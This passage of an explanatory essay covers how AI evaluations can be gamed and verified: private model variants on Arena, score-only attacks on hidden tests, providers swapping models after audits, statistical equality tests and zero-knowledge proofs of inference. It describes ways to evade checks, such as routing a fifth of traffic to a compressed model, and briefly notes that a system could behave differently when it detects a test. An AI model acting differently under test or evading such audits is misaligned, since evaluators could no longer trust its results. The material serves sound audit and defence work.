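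Luck also adds up when several models take the same test. Suppose a provider commits to 20 models, each with a true accuracy of 50%, and they all answer the same 1,000 questions. The standard error of each score, the typical size of its chance deviation, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1000) ≈ 1.6 percentage points.

If the models' mistakes are independent, the best of 20 scores is on average 1.87 standard errors too high, so the winner will score about 53%. A buyer who sees only that score will overrate the model by 3 points.

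### Private variants on a public leaderboard

Something similar has happened on Arena, a website that was formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. Visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed language models and vote for the better one. The company turns the votes into scores. A model that leads another by d points should win a share of their contests equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

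so a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. Visitors keep writing new questions, which makes it hard to memorise the test, but a provider can enter several versions of a model before release and publish only one.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted these private variants for January to March 2025. They found 27 from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for image tasks brought Meta's total to 43. The small company Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none. The researchers disclose that several of them work at Cohere, which competes on Arena.

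Singh and colleagues also tried to measure how much a provider gains by choosing the best variant, first by running a simulation and then by entering their own models in Arena. The table compares their results with those of a simulation by Arena's operators. The last column uses the formula above.

| Comparison | Difference in score | Share of votes it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues' simulation of 20 variants that differ in quality | About 50 points | 57% |
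| Two identical copies of one Cohere model | 17 points (1,069 and 1,052) | 52% |
| Two different versions of a larger Cohere model | 38 points (1,097 and 1,059) | 55% |
| The operators' simulation of 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes | About 11 points | 52% |

The first figure is the least reliable. Elsewhere in the paper, Singh and colleagues put the gain at about 100 points from only 10 variants. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulated gain depends on how widely the researchers chose to spread the variants' scores. It also points out that the difference between the two identical copies is within the margin of error. That is true, but a provider that picks the highest score benefits from this kind of error. The margins on the two copies' scores imply a standard error of about 11 points. If 27 identical copies were scored with that much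 error, the highest score would be about 21 points too high on average.

The operators' *Feedback on Figure 7* makes the better objection that the simulation mixes two effects, real differences in quality and luck. If the variants really differ in quality, picking the best one gives customers a better model, and the operators regard this as part of a benchmark's job. Only the part of the score gain that comes from luck is misleading. It shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so four times as many votes halve it.

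Votes cast after the provider makes its choice are a fresh test without this bias. But if half the votes behind a score were cast before the choice, half the inflation remains. Arena could remove it completely by scoring each released model only on votes cast afterward.

Arena has changed its rules, though not in the way Singh and colleagues wanted. They asked it to publish every result, including those of private variants, and to limit each provider to perhaps three variants at a time. Under the policy LMArena (2025) adopted that May, if more than 10 variants were tested privately, a score stayed "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) drops the threshold of 10, so the score of any model that began as a private entry is preliminary at first, but the policy requires only "enough" new votes. A later version, *Live and Community-Driven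 AI Model Evaluation*, still lets providers test several variants, withdraw an unreleased one and receive the results privately. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the provider can't stop the test.

The software developer Simon Willison complained that the operators' first response to the paper skipped the paper's most interesting point, the unpublished scores. With those scores, readers could see how many attempts a high score took. Arena may also have a commercial reason to keep large providers happy, because it sells evaluations as well as setting the rules. According to Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, its paid evaluation service brings in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. This doesn't show that Arena has favoured anyone.

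### Seeing the test and withdrawing

A provider can also hide failures by withdrawing before the result is official. In the sale that Kang and colleagues designed, the provider receives the questions and answers, and may then withdraw without proving anything. Suppose the target is 95% on 600 claims and the insurer's model has a true accuracy of 93%. The model would reach the target about 3% of the time. By withdrawing whenever it would fail, the insurer could pass after about 35 tests on average. At the prices assumed earlier, each abandoned test costs a buyer $1,206 and gives the insurer 600 labelled claims for training its next model.

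Kang and colleagues combine three defences:

1. **A stake.** The provider deposits $200,000 per model in the earlier example, which makes it expensive to pose as many different companies. A provider that collects $1,200 worth of claims from each abandoned test would have to abandon about 167 tests before the claims were worth as much as the stake. In the longer version of the protocol, where it sees only 100 claims before deciding, it would have to abandon 1,000.
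2. **A record.** Buyers refuse any provider that has failed more than 1% of its tests, and withdrawals count as failures.
3. **A fee.** A provider could improve its record by passing easy tests from fake buyers that it controls. To make up for one abandoned test, it would need 99 of these sham successes, and each costs two fees, one for each side.

They set the fee at N × P / 99, where N is the number of questions and P is the cost of running the model on one. With 600 questions at $0.01 each, the fee is about 6 cents, and 99 shams cost $12. The buyer pays the provider only $6 when it withdraws, so on this calculation cheating loses money.

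But the calculation leaves out the claims, which cost the buyer $1,200 to gather. If the insurer would otherwise have paid that much for them, the fee would need to be about $6 to deter it. The stake doesn't make up the difference, because the protocol doesn't take it from a provider that withdraws at this point. Kang and colleagues count only the fees as the cost of a sham, presumably because a fake buyer wouldn't insist on real proofs. If the escrow program checked the proofs itself, each sham would cost the insurer another $300, or nearly $30,000 for 99 of them.

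The 1% rule is also hard on honest providers. A model needs a true accuracy of nearly 97% to fail no more than 1% of 600-question tests with a 95% target. A new provider that fails its first test has a failure rate of 100%.

These defences depend on everyone acting only for money. Kang and colleagues first assume that nobody will accept a loss to hurt somebody else, then relax this assumption in an appendix, where they make the fee 99 times larger. With a first batch of 100 questions, it comes to $1, and they calculate that a spiteful provider must spend 99 times as much as its victim loses. But they count only the $1 that the buyer pays when the provider withdraws. The provider has also seen 100 questions worth $200, so the real ratio could be much less favourable to the victim.

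For a few dollars, a rival could do more damage by posing as a buyer and submitting claims with wrong answers. An honest insurer would see its model failing and withdraw. If the insurer had taken fewer than 100 tests, that one withdrawal would push its failure rate above 1%, and other buyers would refuse to deal with it.

Even a provider that cares only about money may stand to gain more than the sale. If passing an audit lets the insurer keep wrongly denying 15,000 claims a year, worth $1,000 each, the insurer gains $15 million a year, far more than the stake or the fees.

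An outside auditor has a simpler remedy. It can fail any provider that has seen the questions and doesn't return a valid proof. NIST follows a similar rule in its face recognition tests, described earlier, and publishes the results once it has received a developer's software.

### A public register of attempts

Buyers can enforce a limit on failures only if they can find out about them, which a public register would make possible. Before showing a provider any questions, the evaluator would enter the provider's legal identity, its commitment and the standard it has to meet. Afterwards, the evaluator would record the result or the provider's withdrawal. Nobody could delete an entry. A buyer could then see whether a model had passed on the provider's first attempt or its fortieth. Over forty attempts, the chance of at least one false pass would be up to 2.8%, compared with 0.07% for a single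 attempt.

The register wouldn't need to include tests that a provider runs on its own data. An insurer may compare a thousand candidates on old claims and commit to the best, because the official questions don't affect the choice. Private tests on Arena can also help providers find their best models, as its operators argue, as long as the published score comes from a separate test.

A register would be least useful against a provider that spreads its attempts among several companies or evaluators. Evaluators could require applicants to name their owners, and buyers could ignore any pass that isn't in the register. A register would also reduce providers' privacy. The commitments reveal nothing about the models, but competitors would learn how often a provider had tried and failed. Some providers might decline to take the test, particularly small ones that a public failure would seriously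 harm.

### How much a hidden test gives away

A register lets buyers see earlier attempts, but it doesn't make old questions safe to reuse. Luck and colleagues conclude that if providers see the questions, as they do in commit-sample-prove, evaluators need a continuous supply of new ones. If an evaluator keeps the questions hidden and reveals only scores, whether the test can be reused depends on how much providers can learn about it from the scores.

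Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that needs nothing but scores. On a test of yes/no questions, it goes like this:

1. Submit many lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that score better than 50%.
3. For each question, give the answer that most of the remaining lists give.

Each list kept in step 2 is slightly better than chance on this test, and the vote combines these small advantages. With k submissions and n questions, the gain grows as √(k/n). On a test of 4,000 questions, 1,000 submissions should bring the combined list to about 61% accuracy, while the best single list would reach only about 52.6%. In Blum and Hardt's experiment, the combined list did no better than chance on 8,000 other questions.

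A provider could do this without seeing the questions. It would submit models that answer at random but always give the same answer to the same question, then submit a final model that answers by taking a vote among them.

A model can become fitted to a test without anyone cheating. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 test examples and labels assigned by coin toss. The analyst kept input features that seemed to predict the label in both sets, then built a model from 500 of them. The model scored over 63% on the test set, although no model's true accuracy could exceed 50%. The analyst had used the test set only to check which features to keep, which is a common precaution.

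The simplest defence is for the evaluator to say only "pass" or "fail", and to retire the test as soon as the provider passes. Until then, the provider hears only "fail", so it could have written down its whole sequence of models before the first attempt, and none of them depends on the questions. One hidden test can therefore serve for 100 attempts with at most a 7% chance of a false pass, the same limit as for 100 fresh tests. Dwork and colleagues use this kind of counting in a method called SparseValidate. If the evaluator keeps using the test after one pass, the provider's later models may depend on when that pass came, so the test would need about 14,900 questions instead of 10,000 to keep the limit at 7%.

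Contestants usually want a score, however. Blum and Hardt's Ladder publishes a new score only when a contestant's result beats their previous best by more than a fixed step, and it rounds that score to the nearest step. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With a step of 1 percentage point, a contestant's published score can improve at most about 100 times, however many models they submit, so they learn little about the test. The table shows how the possible error in the leading score grows for k submissions and n questions, leaving out constant factors.

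| Method | Possible error |
|---|---|
| Leaderboard that publishes every score | √(k/n) |
| The Ladder | (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) |
| Limit that no method can beat | √(log(k)/n) |

The Ladder's bound requires a little over 40,000 questions to guarantee an error below 10 percentage points over 1,000 submissions, with a 5% chance of failure. Drawing a separate test for each submission would take about 530,000 questions. The Ladder did much better in practice than its bound suggests, and showed only a small bias under the random-answer attack with 4,000 questions.

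The guarantee assumes that each contestant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of questions needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so if someone has ten accounts, the organiser needs about ten times as many questions. Blum and Hardt suggest a more conservative version that tracks each place on the leaderboard instead of each contestant and doesn't need the assumption.

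Dwork and colleagues' other method, Thresholdout, answers every question about accuracy but usually without revealing anything new:

1. The analyst submits a model, and the method calculates its accuracy on the training set and on the hidden test set.
2. If the two are close, it returns the training accuracy. The analyst learns only that they agree.
3. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the test accuracy with a small random error added, and deducts one unit from a budget.
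4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Both the threshold and the reported accuracy contain random noise, so the analyst can't work out the effect of any single test question. Suppose the analyst submits m models, the budget is B, and every answer should be within τ of the truth except with probability β. The number of test questions needed is then of the order of

(ln(m/β)/τ²) × min{B, √(B × ln(ln(m/β)/τ))}.

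The number of models, m, appears only inside logarithms, so it can grow exponentially with the size of the test, as long as few of the models overfit. In the simulation with random labels, Thresholdout correctly showed that the model performed about as well as guessing.

An evaluator wouldn't need the insurer's training data to use this method. Dwork and colleagues note that any estimate can replace the training accuracy, so the insurer could state the accuracy it expects and the evaluator could confirm or correct it.

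However, the formula's constants are large. For 100 models, a margin of 10 percentage points, a 5% chance of error and the smallest possible budget, the full formula requires about 1.4 million questions, compared with about 41,500 in total for 100 separate tests. It requires fewer questions than separate tests only with more than about 3,000 models. Dwork and colleagues used less noise in their experiments than the proof requires and still prevented overfitting, but an evaluator who does the same loses the guarantee.

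### Did reuse do harm in practice?

Researchers have reused some public test sets for years, apparently without the damage that these attacks suggest. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image benchmarks that researchers had used intensively for almost a decade, following the original procedures as closely as they could. They then retested a wide range of models.

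| Benchmark | Drop in accuracy on the new test | Gain on the new test for each point gained on the old one |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3 to 15 percentage points | 1.7 points |
| ImageNet | 11 to 14 percentage points | 1.1 points |

The last column suggests that overfitting did not cause the drops. Researchers who built later models had more old results to learn from, so if reuse had inflated the scores, those models' scores should have fallen the most. They fell the least, and the ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues think the scores dropped because the new images were slightly harder. When they selected only the easiest candidate images for the new ImageNet test, the models came close to their original scores.

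Blum and Hardt found little overfitting in a real Kaggle contest on judging photo quality, which had 200 teams and 1,785 valid submissions. Public scores were no better than scores on hidden data. They suggest that contestants who only check whether a new model clearly beats their last one are in effect running the Ladder themselves.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) also cites a new test set for the digit-recognition benchmark MNIST that showed no overfitting. Model similarity, the explanation in the paper's title, would also reduce the error in the earlier example of 20 models. If any two of them gave the same answer to 90% of the questions, their scores would vary less, and the best score would be only about 1.3 points too high instead of 3.

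These findings are reassuring about rankings, but less so for a buyer who needs a minimum accuracy. One widely used type of network scored 93.0% on the old CIFAR-10 test and 84.9% on the new one. It would have passed a 90% standard on the old test and failed it on the new one, whatever the reason for the drop. The researchers were also mostly trying to build better models, while a provider that wants to pass with a bad model has no reason to limit itself to honest improvements.

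Later findings on language models only partly match those of the older studies. If the operators' estimate for Arena is right, choosing among variants inflates scores modestly, much as the older studies would suggest. Reuse does more harm when developers train on the questions, as the leaks from SWE-bench Verified and GPQA showed. Private testing can also give developers questions to train on. When Singh and colleagues entered three variants instead of one, the share of Arena's questions they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

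They then trained models on mixes with different shares of Arena data. As that share rose from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but performance on other tasks improved little. The operators reply that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to votes by people. But a fixed audit test would be open to much the same kind of preparation, and a provider could use the actual questions from the last audit.

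## Is the model in use the one that was tested?

A provider that has honestly passed a fresh test can still serve its customers a different model, which is called model switching. Our insurer could commit to an accurate model, pass the audit with it, and then decide real claims with one that denies more of them. A published hash doesn't prevent this because it doesn't show which model is answering customers, so somebody has to check the answers against the commitment.

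Providers that swap models often do so to save on computing costs. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that sells access to a model with 405 billion parameters but answers with a cheaper related model with 70 billion. South and colleagues imagine a vendor that trains a model to be safer, which somewhat lowers its performance, then publishes the safety results and serves the version without the extra training.

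### What the commitment has to cover

The weights and architecture of a simple regression fully determine its answers. A service built on a language model has many more parts, and changing any of them can change what customers receive. The table draws on the list of these parts in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026), with invented examples for our insurer.

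| Part | What it is | What the insurer could do after the test |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers set by training | Use weights trained to deny more claims |
| Architecture | The arrangement of the calculations | Skip some layers to save computing |
| Numerical precision | The number of bits for each number | Round 16-bit weights to 8 bits |
| System prompt | Standing instructions added to every question | Tell the model to deny doubtful claims |
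| Tools and retrieval | Programs and documents the model can consult | Supply an outdated list of covered treatments |
| Sampling settings | Rules for choosing among likely words | Make the answers more random |
| Filters | Software that screens questions and answers | Send long claims to a weaker model |

Ristea and Mavroudis also include the serving software, the hardware and the rules that route each request to a machine.

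Suppose the insurer's system prompt tells the model to approve any claim that the policy covers. The day after the audit, the insurer adds a line telling it to deny claims with missing paperwork. The weight file is the same, so its hash still matches, but a customer who has lost a receipt no longer gets paid. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) reports that rogue employees or bad updates altered the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot on X, three times in 2025. A weight hash would also miss faults in the serving software. That same year, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone detected them, and at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

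A provider can cover the whole system by committing to each part separately and publishing a single hash of the list of commitments. It can then reveal its system prompt, for example, while keeping the weights secret. But services change all the time. OpenAI's older interface returns a short code with each answer, meant to identify the configuration that produced it. Over two months in 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 11,600 of these codes for each of six model names, using one prompt and fixed settings. They found between 37 and 223 different codes for each name, and between 37 and 163 even for the four names that include a date and should therefore be stable.

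OpenAI doesn't fully document what the code covers, so many of these changes may have had no effect on the answers. But a provider that hashed every detail of its service would constantly need new commitments, and no evaluator could repeat the audit each time. The provider and evaluator have to agree in advance which changes require a new test. A new system prompt probably should require one, while a replacement server might need only a check that the answers stay the same. A commitment also can't prevent an unchanged system from acting differently if it detects a test, which it could do.

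### When the name stays the same

Most customers know a model only by its name, which, unlike a hash, can stay the same when the model changes. In April 2025 an OpenAI training update made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and the company reversed it within four days. The name didn't change. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that researchers who had tested the model a few days earlier therefore couldn't tell whether their findings still applied.

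Together AI, which hosts other developers' models, went further. On January 29, 2026, it redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with about twice as many parameters. Chauvin and colleagues detected the change from the answers alone, and the company's public changelog also lists it. After the switch, the older model's test scores were no longer evidence about the answers customers got under its name. Together AI announced the switch, but a customer whose software kept using the old name could easily have missed it.

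### A proof with each answer

South and colleagues propose using the same kind of proof that certified the score to show that the model in use is the one that was tested. The provider sends a proof with each answer. The customer checks the proof and compares its hash with the one in the published evaluation. If the proof is valid and the hashes match, the tested weights produced that answer.

The proof also covers the architecture and the rounding, which are built into the circuit. A system prompt needs extra care because it is part of the model's input. The provider can publish it, or commit to it and prove that the committed text preceded the customer's question. If the model samples randomly, an insurer that picks its own random numbers could generate ten decisions on a claim, send the one that denies it, and give a valid proof for that decision. It could not do this if it had to calculate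 the random numbers from the customer's question and a secret seed it had already committed to.

Proofs take much longer to produce than answers, so South and colleagues suggest "predict, then prove". The provider answers at once, saves the input and output, and produces the proof later or only when a customer demands one. South and colleagues acknowledge that a late proof is slightly weaker, because it shows that the provider has the certified model and that this model gives the same answer, but another model may have produced the answer at the time.

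The insurer could therefore decide claims with a harsher model and run the certified one only when challenged. If the two models agree on the challenged claim, the proof succeeds, and the switch hasn't harmed that customer. If they disagree, the insurer can't produce a proof. Customers who never ask for a proof are protected only if enough others do.

Since a proof costs money, South and colleagues suggest rewarding customers whose challenges expose a mismatch. If one challenged answer in 50 is false and each proof costs the customer $0.50, a reward of $25 covers the customer's costs on average.

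### Checking a random sample

Kang and colleagues turn such challenges into a contract for customers who buy many answers. Suppose a smaller insurer pays ours to decide its claims, and has already verified the model's accuracy. The work proceeds in rounds of K claims, and Z is again the cost of proving one answer:

1. The customer puts 2 × K × Z into escrow. The provider puts in β × K × Z, where β is a number of at least 2 that they agree between them.
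2. The customer gives the escrow program hashes of its questions and sends the questions to the provider, which checks the hashes.
3. The provider answers without proofs, and the customer gives the escrow program a hash of each question joined to its answer.
4. Before the round ends, the customer can contest any of the answers.
5. The provider has to prove the contested answers. If it succeeds, the customer pays 2 × Z for each. If it fails, the customer gets the provider's whole deposit.

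The provider doesn't know which answers it will have to prove until it has given them all, so it can't behave well only on those. However, no step has the provider check the hashes in step 3, so a dishonest customer could record a false answer, contest it and collect the deposit. Having both sides sign each answer would solve this.

If a share p of the answers is false and the customer contests n answers at random, the chance of missing every false one is about (1 − p)^n. The table applies this formula to the sample sizes that Kang and colleagues recommend. Their costs are for a small image-recognition model.

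| False answers | Answers to check | Chance of missing them all | Cost of the proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 72 | 2.5% | $7.65 |
| 2.5% | 183 | 1.0% | $19.43 |
| 1% | 366 | 2.5% | $38.86 |

The middle row is stricter than the others. Kang and colleagues used a standard method, the Clopper-Pearson interval, for all three rows, but it gives 183 checks for 2%. For 2.5%, about 146 checks would be enough. The error is on the safe side and costs the customer about $4.

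The number of checks needed doesn't grow with the number of answers, so 366 checks work for a million claims as well as for ten thousand. The checks limit the share of answers that differ from those of the certified model. If that model's true error is at most 9%, as in the earlier example, and at most 1% of the answers differ from its own, at most 10% of the decisions are wrong. This assumes that the customer's claims resemble those in the test.

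One percent of a million claims is still 10,000, and an insurer might alter fewer than that. If the insurer falsifies one answer in a thousand, 366 checks have only a 31% chance of catching it, but repeating them every month for a year raises the chance to nearly 99%.

Whether customers will check depends on the deposits. With 1,000 claims, Z = $0.50 and β = 2, the insurer deposits $1,000. Contesting 366 answers costs the customer $366 if they are all genuine, so a customer who cares only about the deposit will check only if they think the chance of finding a false answer is at least 27%. Raising β to 10 lowers this threshold to about 7%. A customer who would suffer from false answers has another reason to check.

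### OATH and FairProof

A policyholder with a single claim can't check 366 answers. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) instead uses an auditor to check the provider for all the customers. The provider first commits to its model and proves that the model treats two groups fairly on calibration data. Customers then get their answers without proofs, but give the auditor commitments to their queries so that the provider can't alter its records later. At the audit, the provider proves that the recorded decisions were fair and, for a random sample of them, that the committed model produced them.

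This has two advantages over a single test before release. The provider can't prepare an easier test, because the test consists of what customers asked. And when winter storms change the mix of claims, the new claims enter the audit without anyone drawing a new sample.

OATH checks fairness between groups, such as men and women. FairProof's certificates show each customer that the model treats similar people similarly, whatever group they belong to. The figures in the table come from Franzese and colleagues, who compare their own system, OATH, with FairProof.

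| | OATH | FairProof |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the assurance | Groups of customers, after an audit | Each customer, with the decision |
| Time added for the customer | About 0.2 seconds | About 4 minutes |
| Size of the model | Up to 42.5 million parameters | 130 parameters |
| What it gives up | Proof of each decision | Speed, larger models and any guarantee about groups |

OATH also works only for models that turn a score into a yes/no decision. *FairZK* (2025) notes that OATH needs an auditor who stays online while the provider serves customers. Someone has to pay that auditor for as long as the service runs.

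Neither system measures accuracy. An insurer that denies every claim could satisfy both systems, because it treats men and women alike and similar people alike. Accuracy is harder to monitor this way because nobody knows the correct decision on a new claim until someone has investigated it. Both systems also certify only the cases they check, though Luck and colleagues suggest looking for a statistical analysis that would extend the guarantee to the population.

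OATH can still support an accuracy test indirectly. If the insurer's model has passed commit-sample-prove, and OATH's random checks show that the same committed model is answering customers, the earlier result applies to the service too. The evaluator needs labelled claims only for the original test.

### Comparing answers with a reference copy

All these proofs need the provider's cooperation, and they are still too slow for the largest language models. An outsider can instead send prompts to the service and compare its answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. The comparison has to be statistical because language models usually generate text partly at random, so two copies of the same model rarely give identical answers.

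Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, put the same prompts to both models and count the positions at which two answers to a prompt have the same token. Writing R for the average count between two answers from the reference copy, S for two answers from the service, and B for one answer from each, they calculate

R + S − 2B.

This value is close to zero if the models are the same, because answers from different sources then match as often as answers from the same source. To see whether a larger value could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate the value each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value at least that large, the tester reports a difference.

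With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test detected compressed or watermarked models with a median probability of 77.4%. It detected nearly every swap between unrelated models, but only about 75% of swaps between the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, the kind of swap that would save a host the most money.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tried it on 31 endpoints, the internet addresses through which software reaches a model, at nine companies offering Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. The researchers set the false alarm rate at 1%, so chance is unlikely to explain so many. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The researchers disclose this connection and write that they didn't share the results with any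 of the companies before publication.

Cai and colleagues warn that ordinary variations in serving software can also trigger the test, so a detected difference doesn't show that a company is cheating. They also found that a dishonest provider can evade the test. When the provider answered only 20% of requests with a compressed model, the test flagged it about 5% of the time, no more often than it flagged an honest provider.

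Benchmark scores didn't reliably reveal the compression either. A compressed Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters scored 77.8% on MMLU, compared with 78.2% for the original. The version with 8 billion parameters lost more on a mathematics test, falling from 20.4% to 15.2%.

A provider can also watch for familiar test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. The defence, as for an accuracy test, is to use new questions that the provider can't anticipate. Ristea and Mavroudis add that these questions should look like ordinary traffic and come from varied accounts and locations.

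Some interfaces also return the probability the model gave to each token, which makes comparison much more sensitive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) shows that these probabilities can reveal a single step of additional training. But providers can withhold them, and in March 2025 four of the 11 providers Cai and colleagues surveyed did so.

Chauvin and colleagues get similar sensitivity from the answers alone. At its least random setting, a model normally gives the same first token every time. On a few inputs, two tokens tie for first place, so the answer varies, and a tiny change to the weights is enough to break the tie. The researchers find five such inputs and later send each one three times. If the two tokens are still equally likely, the chance of three identical answers is 1/4 for one input and (1/4)^5, about one in a thousand, for all five.

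They monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight, including Together AI's redirect. Even hourly checks would cost only about 52 cents per endpoint a year. The method can detect a change, but not what changed or whether it matters. It also can't show that the service was running the tested model to begin with, so an evaluator should record the first answers during the test.

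When a model's weights are secret, the developer's own service may be the only reference copy an outsider has, but it is enough to check resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 unofficial services that claim to pass requests on to well-known models and that researchers had used in 187 papers. They tested 24 endpoints at three of these services. Eleven failed a test that identifies models by their style of answering, and three more looked suspicious. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through the official service and about 37% through the unofficial ones. The identification test is not conclusive, but whatever caused the 47-point gap, a score from such a service can't be used to judge Google's model.

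### Signed answers from secure hardware

Cai and colleagues conclude that no software test available to customers is reliable against a determined provider, and they recommend running the service in a secure enclave. In their trial with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a GPU, the enclave reduced throughput by 15% for a single request and by 3% for 64 requests at once.

Ristea and Mavroudis propose that the enclave attest to the whole configuration, including the weights, and sign every answer with a key tied to that attestation. Changing the system prompt would then change the attestation, even though the weight hash stayed the same. Customers would still have to check the signatures on their answers. Otherwise, a provider could keep the audited system running in an enclave and send most requests to another machine.

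## What it costs to prove a score

When a provider commits to a model before seeing the test, the audit's costs come from making the commitment, proving the model's answers, and writing questions the provider hasn't seen. The commitment is almost free. A processor that hashes one gigabyte per second can hash a 400-gigabyte file of weights in less than seven minutes, and publishing the hash costs nothing. Whether an evaluator can afford the audit therefore depends on the cost of the proofs and the questions.

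### Turning a model's calculations into equations

A proof of a model's answer is a proof about equations over a finite field. In the simplest case, the field consists of the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime and arithmetic starts again from 0 on reaching p. The provider gets from a neural network to such equations as follows:

1. It rounds the weights and inputs to whole numbers, because the proof system doesn't handle ordinary decimals.
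2. It writes an equation for each piece of arithmetic. If the model multiplies a by b to get c, the equation is a × b − c = 0.
3. Some steps are not sums or products, such as replacing every negative number with zero. For these, it lists all the permitted pairs of input and output in a table, and proves that each pair the model used appears there.
4. It commits to all the intermediate values and proves that they satisfy every equation.

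The arithmetic must never wrap around p unnoticed. If p were 7, 12 would equal 5, and a provider could "prove" that 3 × 4 = 5. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a prime of about 2.1 billion, and one step in a large language model can add up enough products to reach a quarter of that. The proof therefore has to include limits on the size of the numbers.

Most of the arithmetic in a language model consists of multiplying weights by inputs and adding up the results. Provers for large models usually handle these sums with a method called sumcheck. Suppose the provider claims that 2ⁿ terms add up to v. It numbers the terms with n binary digits and treats them as the values of a polynomial f(x₁, …, xₙ) at points where every x is 0 or 1. In the first round, it adds up the terms over every digit except x₁ and sends the resulting polynomial, g(x₁). The evaluator checks that

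g(0) + g(1) = v,

then picks a random number r. The provider now has to show that the sum with x₁ = r equals g(r), which has one digit fewer. After n rounds, only a single value of f is left to check. A provider that lied about v must send a false polynomial at some point. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so the chance that the lie survives is at most n × d divided by the number of values r can take. For a million terms and d = 2, this is about 40 in 2^124 with the range that Solberg uses.

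The evaluator needs only 20 short rounds for a million terms, but the provider has to process all million in the first round, half a million in the second, and so on. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, give further reasons why the provider's work takes so much computation. AI chips are fast at arithmetic on 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, but proofs use numbers of 31 to 256 bits. The provider also has to commit to every intermediate value, and there are usually far more of these than weights. For one 4,096-token text and a model with 32.5 billion parameters, Solberg's prover commits to 117 billion numbers and looks up 108 billion table entries.

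The proof also has to show that the weights are the committed ones. Kang and colleagues did this by recomputing the hash inside each proof, which took about as much computation as proving the model's answer. Newer systems instead commit to the weights once, in a form that every later proof can use. This commitment takes longer to compute than an ordinary hash. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters. At that rate, a model with 400 billion parameters would take about 15 hours.

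### From small image models to large language models

Kang and colleagues proved the outputs of three versions of MobileNet, a small image-recognition model. A proof for one image took between 92 and 851 seconds, not counting the time to hash the weights. They estimated that, with hashing included, an accuracy check on the smallest version would cost $64 for 600 images and $1,590 for 14,979. That is about 11 cents an image, so 10,000 images would cost about $1,060. That version was also inaccurate, with the right label among its top five guesses for only 59% of images.

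Language models seemed out of reach for longer. As late as March 2026, *NanoZK* (2026) measured complete proofs only for small building blocks and extrapolated to GPT-2, a language model from 2019. By November there were two systems for models hundreds of times larger, Solberg's and FlashProve. Anthropic built FlashProve with academic and industry partners and announced it in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). The table compares both systems with the nanoGPT proofs of South and colleagues and with zkLLM, a system from 2024.

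| System | Parameters in the model | What the provider proved | Time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | 250,000 | One output token | 2,781 seconds | Yes |
| zkLLM | 13 billion | One text of 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | 32.5 billion | One text of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | No |
| FlashProve | 400 billion, about 17 billion used per token | 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | 223 seconds | Yes |

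Solberg calculates that Sable needs 40 to 64 times less time than zkLLM per parameter and token. Part of that gain comes from a newer graphics processor, and part may come from leaving out zero knowledge. According to 智东西's *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026), a Chinese news report, an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model used for FlashProve. The proof filled 93.6 gigabytes and took another 17.7 hours to check. VerInf ran on a much smaller machine, a DGX Spark, but hardware can't explain most of the difference between VerInf and FlashProve.

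### The price of a 10,000-question test

Suppose our insurer has a language model the size of the one in the FlashProve trial, and each question, with its answer, takes 1,024 tokens. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports a speed of about 110 tokens per second on one H100, a data-centre GPU. The proofs would then take

10,000 × 1,024 / 110 ≈ 93,000 seconds,

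or about 26 hours. Committing to the weights adds 39 minutes, once per model. If the machine rents for $3 an hour, the insurer pays about $80, less than a cent per question. At zkLLM's speed, a model with 13 billion parameters would have needed about 46 days for the same amount of text.

The evaluator also has to check the proofs, which total about 188 gigabytes and take 21 seconds each on a single processor thread. A machine with 24 threads could check them all in about two and a half hours, if the threads don't slow one another down.

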